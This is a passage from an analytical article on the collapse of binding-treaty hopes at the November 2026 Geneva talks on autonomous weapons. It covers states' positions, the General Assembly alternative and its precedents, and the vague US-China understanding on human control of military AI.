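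The main supporters of a binding protocol were Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. They wanted states to negotiate it within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a report in the Guardian. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch thought states could negotiate a treaty in 15 months and dismissed an American proposal to allow five years for settling a mandate. The cluster munitions treaty shows that 15 months can be enough, but the states that wrote it did not need Russia's consent.

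The talks ended shortly before 5 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November. According to Jurist, delegates approved a draft final document that gives the expert group a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to elaborate an instrument. The group will then recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Blick's *A Genève, 128 Etats posent les bases d'un cadre* (2026) reports that the conference's president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, said some countries had rejected the word "negotiate" but accepted "elaborate". Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) names Russia as the country that refused, and quotes the mandate as "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

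The change of verb may matter less than it seems. In 2019 the UN General Assembly adopted a Russian proposal for a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and that committee produced a binding treaty in 2024. But its mandate named a convention from the start, and its members could vote if they failed to reach consensus. The new mandate on autonomous weapons does not name a convention or allow a vote.

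Negotiations can also produce a treaty when their mandate leaves the legal form open. In December 2002 the CCW's parties told their experts to negotiate an instrument on explosive remnants of war, without specifying that it would be a treaty. Less than a year later they adopted it as Protocol V. However, that protocol mostly deals with clearing up after a war and requires no government to give up a weapon, so governments had less reason to resist it.

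Switzerland's foreign ministry called the result "a significant step forward", according to Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down and said it does not really open the way to a binding instrument. The mandate improves slightly on the previous one, since the group now has to draft an instrument instead of elements for one. But the states that prevented a treaty mandate in November can also block a recommendation in 2028.

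### Where the main powers stand

Russia opposes new restrictions and would let each state decide what form human control takes. It wants to keep the subject in the CCW and considers other forums counterproductive. The CCW suits its position because it can block a text there. According to Bot Mutiny, diplomats accused Russia of filibustering in November, and the Guardian's report contained no Russian response.

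The United States prefers voluntary norms. The same diplomats said that American delegates, unlike Russia's, had looked for a text everyone could accept. In practice, the American position would favour a declaration or an agreed interpretation, which could clarify how the rules on attacks apply but could not legally require an off switch.

China told the September meeting that it supports developing rules within the CCW by consensus, and in November it was reportedly willing to accept a new protocol. In a 2022 working paper, China described unacceptable autonomous weapons as lethal systems that, among other things, operate without human intervention throughout, cannot be stopped once started, and kill indiscriminately. If a protocol banned only weapons that met all of these criteria, it would not cover a drone with a working abort command, so China could support a treaty that prohibited very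 little.

The European positions are harder to summarise. Bot Mutiny lists European and NATO states among those willing to accept a protocol, but also names the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Türkiye, Japan and South Korea among countries that resisted a binding law. France had said in September that the next mandate could be to negotiate, and that it would work towards whatever could command consensus. Several of these governments may accept a treaty if everyone joins, but reject one that would bind them and not Russia.

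### The General Assembly

States can avoid the consensus rule by turning to the UN General Assembly, which can decide by vote. In December 2024 the Assembly adopted resolution 79/62 on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, which led to two days of consultations in New York in May 2025. In November 2025 its First Committee approved a further resolution by 156 votes to 5, with Russia and the United States among those opposed. These resolutions do not bind states, but the Assembly can also convene treaty negotiations, as it did for the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons.

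The Arms Trade Treaty is the most encouraging precedent. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it at a conference that required consensus. Supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3. China abstained but joined the treaty in 2020. A large majority of states could do the same with a protocol on autonomous weapons if they had a finished text. The expert group may produce one by 2028, even if a single state then blocks its adoption in Geneva.

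But many states that want a treaty do not want to negotiate it outside the CCW. In a September speech, South Africa called for a clear negotiating mandate but warned against moving the talks elsewhere. India also opposed parallel rules. A process outside the CCW would therefore probably start with far fewer than 98 states.

### The American–Chinese understanding of November 2026

While delegates were meeting in Geneva, Presidents Trump and Xi also discussed the subject in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). No written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports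 in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

An earlier understanding between the United States and China was narrower. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House summary of their meeting. This is easier to apply because it is fairly clear which decision it covers.

The term "military decisions" is vague. An officer who launches a Harpy to search for radars has made a military decision, so a person was involved, even though nobody chose the radar it later destroyed. On that reading, neither army would have to change anything. If a person has to be involved in each strike, the understanding would rule out every autonomous weapon, including the guns both navies use against missiles. It is very unlikely that either leader meant that.

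Bot Mutiny reports that in Geneva the United States mentioned the presidents' discussion of "human control" but remained reluctant to accept a binding treaty. In March, American delegates had refused to accept the term as a legal standard. A government can consistently endorse human control as policy and reject it as law, so Bessent's remark is poor evidence that the American position on a treaty has changed. A written version would be useful to the expert group only if it specified whether a decision made before launch is enough to count as human control.
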